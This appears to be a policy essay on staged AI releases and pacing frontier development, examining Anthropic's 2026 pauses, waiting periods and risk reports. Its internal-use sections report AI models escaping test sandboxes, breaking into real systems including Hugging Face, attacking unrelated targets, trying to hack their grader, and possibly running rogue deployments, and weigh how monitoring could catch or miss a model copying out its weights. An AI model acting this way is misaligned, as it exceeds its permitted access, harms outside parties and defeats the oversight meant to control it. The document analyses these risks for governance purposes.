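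This is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back one stage because of what it learned from the previous one. After months of seeing how people tried to get around Fable's filters, Anthropic decided that the same filters would not be enough for stronger models. It was enforcing the "filter, then release" constraint from the two-by-two table at the start.

Still, Anthropic has not said what standard the filters must meet, how far short they fell, or who will decide when they meet it. It could end the pause because the filters have improved or because a rival has released something better. Outsiders could tell which if Anthropic published a target in advance, such as how long skilled testers must go without finding a serious jailbreak.

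### Favoured access and commercial motives

Critics complain that staged releases favour the organisations the developer chooses. A security company with Mythos Preview could find flaws that its competitors missed, and a large bank could fix its systems months before a small one. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber abilities, yet by June it had given access to about 200. Anthropic replied that it had chosen organisations whose software protects many others. For most of the June group, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

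That is a good reason to start with large providers, but it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the best 200. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users. This would bring in a wider range of testers, who would not have to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Amazon's report shows that a partner will sometimes find fault, but Amazon is so important to Anthropic that it had little to fear. After the June order, an outside party, the US government, decided which organisations could regain Mythos 5 first, but all of them were American, so the choice was hardly neutral towards foreign defenders.

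The other complaint is that restricted releases are good advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also tells customers how capable it is. Karpf (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*) noted in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while Amodei called for a slower pace, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its shares rose when it announced its delays 11 days later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

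Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The rise in the share price makes the November pause weaker evidence of this, since investors did not treat it as a loss. They may have valued the company's reputation for caution, or expected the delay to be short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice.

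A restriction that serves a developer's commercial interests may still be necessary. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks, and Mozilla's 271 repairs were real. But a developer seeking profit could restrict a model for longer than safety requires, or release it as soon as a competitor appears. Outsiders can check for this only if the developer states its conditions for the next stage before it knows how the market will react.

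### What would have happened otherwise?

Nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026. No catastrophe is known to have followed Glasswing, but the programme may have prevented one or may never have been needed. The flaw counts don't show the programme's effect either, because partners would have found some of the flaws with public models, and attackers might never have found others.

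Mozilla's figures come closest to a comparison, because the same team used a public model on one version of Firefox and Mythos Preview on another. They suggest that early access helped defenders find many more flaws. The versions contained different code, though, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. The figures also don't show how many attacks the repairs prevented.

Anthropic could have learned more by choosing some recipients at random. Suppose it had 200 qualified applicants in April and room for only 50. It could have admitted the most critical ones directly and drawn lots for the remaining places. It could then have estimated the benefit of early access by comparing how quickly the lottery winners fixed serious flaws with how quickly the applicants who had to wait until June did. The estimate would be too low, because a fix to shared code protects everyone who uses it.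 The group would also be too small to measure the effect on rare catastrophes. But planners would have a measured deployment rate instead of an assumed one, and Anthropic could still do this with the next group it admits.

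## Must safeguards also come before training and internal use?

A staged release controls which outsiders get a model, but the developer's own staff usually have it first. The two-by-two table at the start lists every state in which the public lacks the model as safe. That is correct for the danger the table covers, an outsider using the model to attack computers, but other dangers begin inside the company.

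A planner can add them to the map by splitting the developer's internal work into four steps:

- W: secure the systems that will hold the weights
- T: train the model
- K: set up monitoring and controls on the model
- U: use the model in the company's own research

The company has four steps to order: securing the weights (W), training the model (T), finishing the controls (K), and letting staff use the model (U). Training has to come before use, which leaves 12 possible orders, and a rule about public release permits all of them. If the weights must be secure before training creates them, and the controls must work before staff use the model, three orders remain. If the company can finish the controls only by testing them on the trained model, the only safe order is W, T, K, U.

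### What can go wrong before release

A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as they exist, so criminals can run the model without the developer's filters before any customer has used it.

A model can also do harm by itself during testing. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a test at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that several OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Delaying a public release would not have prevented the break-in.

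Anthropic then searched its own records. In four tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They were running without the usual hacking safeguards, as is standard in such tests. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

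A planner who lists only "staff" and "public" as access tiers could miss contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on these contractor chats until April 2026.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing.

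The remaining danger is that a model speeds up the building of its successor. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the earlier example of a growing queue, the tenth capability waited a year for its safeguard. If AI halves the time between capabilities but doesn't speed up safety work, the tenth waits 21 months. If AI also halves the time needed for each safeguard, the wait is six months. The danger therefore depends largely on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

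### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's August assessment included a model that the company does not plan to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic calls it Model 2 and considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A policy that required safeguards only before public release would not require any for Model 2.

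Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before it deploys them internally. In the report, it also describes automated checks of what models have done, isolated environments, reviews of code changes, and filters that block some actions as they happen.

Anthropic separates reversible threats from irreversible ones. If a model plants a flaw in code, for example, staff can repair the flaw once they find it. For irreversible threats, it focuses on the possibility that a model copies its own weights out of the company or keeps running inside the company without permission. Anthropic concludes that catastrophic harm of either kind is "likely to be mitigated".

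Mowshowitz summarises the argument about reversible threats as saying that, to succeed even once, a model would have to think about its plan so much that monitoring would catch it at least once. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Over ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 89%. But if a model can escape on its first attempt, the company has only one 20% chance to catch it, and the alarm must come in time to stop it. Irreversible threats therefore require much better monitoring, or barriers that work even when monitoring fails.

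Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little harm. He also points out that the company overlooked the test incidents until OpenAI's break-in prompted a search. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

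### Meeting a threshold before the models arrive

Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research bears more directly on internal use than its other thresholds do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On November 9, Anthropic judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its report on the model's safety tests, that the model did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold.

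Both judgements can be correct, because one is about a single model and the other is about the whole company, including the progress it expects from future models. A policy that covered only individual models would have required nothing new in November.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, is the most detailed outside evidence. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis of the test scores, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,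 but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also argues that doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. The policy's example is an 81-fold gain in a year. Algorithms must then improve 27-fold instead of threefold if computing still only triples, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of algorithmic improvement with the same computing takes $3^2 = 9$ times as much labour. She puts the speed-up at perhaps tenfold, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report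 about twelvefold.

The same shift towards algorithms means that a regulator would do better to base a threshold on direct measurements of capabilities than on the size of a training run. In December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations to train, so a rule that applied only to training runs above that size would miss most of them.

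### Amodei's proposals

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

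He proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to reveal the problems that matter now. He argued that an extra year or two with current models to study could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom advises pausing late for similar reasons.

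In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. **Testing and auditing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders working inside each company check its safety practices.
4. **A speed limit:** companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait.
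5. **Pacing:** the government slows the whole frontier, for example by blocking models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay quotes him.

These principles would extend legal requirements that safeguards come first to cover training and internal use. Amodei would also let the government block an internal deployment that put the public at unacceptable risk. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limiting the computing power used for AI research instead, but prefers blocking models because that gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

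The heads of rival companies OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported the September call on the day the essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. OpenAI's agreement does not by itself oblige it to hold back any step beyond those already in its Preparedness Framework.

In July, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They explain that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

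### What each pause is for

Anthropic also unilaterally delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better weight security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment and related work.

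For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on improving later models' capabilities. It calls this wait an experiment. Separately, it limited staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Together with the pause in general releases, this makes four kinds of delay:

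| Step that waits | What Anthropic wants first | When the wait ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next model | Better security and alignment | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | No date announced |
| Using a new model for capabilities research | Experience with a waiting period | After 14 days |
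| General release of new frontier models | Better misuse filters | When the filters are good enough |

The pretraining delay puts W before T, and the limit on internal use puts K before U. Both depend on Anthropic's own judgement of its safeguards. Amodei said he could extend the pretraining delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The company could make that condition easier to check by naming results that would extend the delay, such as hired attackers still reaching the weights, or monitoring missing too many of the rogue actions that testers had planted.

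The 14-day wait has a fixed end, so an unfinished safeguard would not prolong it. The wait can still reveal problems, because staff may use the model for safety research and other work during it. But two weeks is short. If a serious fault takes an average of 60 days of monitored use to appear, and is equally likely to appear on any day, the chance of seeing it is 21% within 14 days, 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90 days. The wait also doesn't prevent theft or an escape while staff are using the model.

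### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate what these measures would achieve. In Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group puts the effect of the pretraining delay at a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though it thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting periods do more if a developer applies them to every improved model:

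| Wait before each new model joins capabilities research | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also medians, and the group stresses that the figures for the longer wait are highly uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

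A simple formula shows why this matters. If a new model would make research $s$ times as fast as the old one, holding it back for $w$ days costs

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

days of progress. With a 14-day wait and a model that speeds up research by 20%, the cost is 2.3 days. The costs add up over many models.

The formula is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, but it also shows how a six-week delay in getting a model can set research back by only a few days. If the next model would speed up research by 7%, getting it 42 days later sets research back by 2.7 days. If the speedup would be 50%, the setback is 14 days. The formula leaves out the move of staff to safety work, which slows capabilities research further, and the computing power that the delay frees for other experiments, which speeds it up.

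Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing how much ground Anthropic loses to its competitors, while the AI Futures Project is estimating when dangerous capabilities arrive. The two are connected, because if the delay sets Anthropic's progress back only a few days, Anthropic loses little of its lead and there is less reason to fear that the delay will help less careful rivals.

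Even so, a short pause can be worthwhile if it changes the order of the steps. The six-week pause avoids an unsafe state if Anthropic uses it to put protections for the next model's weights in place before training produces them, but not if Anthropic restarts in January with security unchanged.

### Too small, harmful or self-serving?

Many critics want far more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing slowing to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after the November essay. He thinks the driver needs to stop. Gould and Bostock add that the proposed waits are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei himself said could greatly reduce the risk.

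Lifland and colleagues welcome the waiting period but think it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing to China. They also prefer limits on research computing to Amodei's plan to block models that lack adequate safeguards. They note that decisions to block a model would involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

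Others think slowing down is a mistake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, publicly opposed it two days before Amodei's September essay, and Parekh agrees with him. Amodei accepts part of the usual case against pausing, since he opposes a halt that would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends this middle position. He argues that if the future has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when somebody else does, it is a bad bet for Anthropic to stop alone.

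With those numbers, a short delay can still be worthwhile. If Anthropic would otherwise be certain to lead, and the delay creates a 5% chance that a rival overtakes it, the delay loses 1 percentage point. The extra safety work makes up for this if it raises Anthropic's own 80% by slightly more than that. A halt that made a rival certain to take the lead would lose 20 points, and Anthropic's later safety work could not make up for that unless the rival adopted the results.

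Some also suspect Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that an earlier call for a slowdown, in June, came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Jacob Young replies that a false claim this public would probably provoke a whistleblower.

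Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who include staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, are better placed to check whether the company had scheduled a training run for November, what it used its computers for instead, and which security work was complete when training began. Their findings would help outsiders most if Anthropic let them publish before the January run starts.
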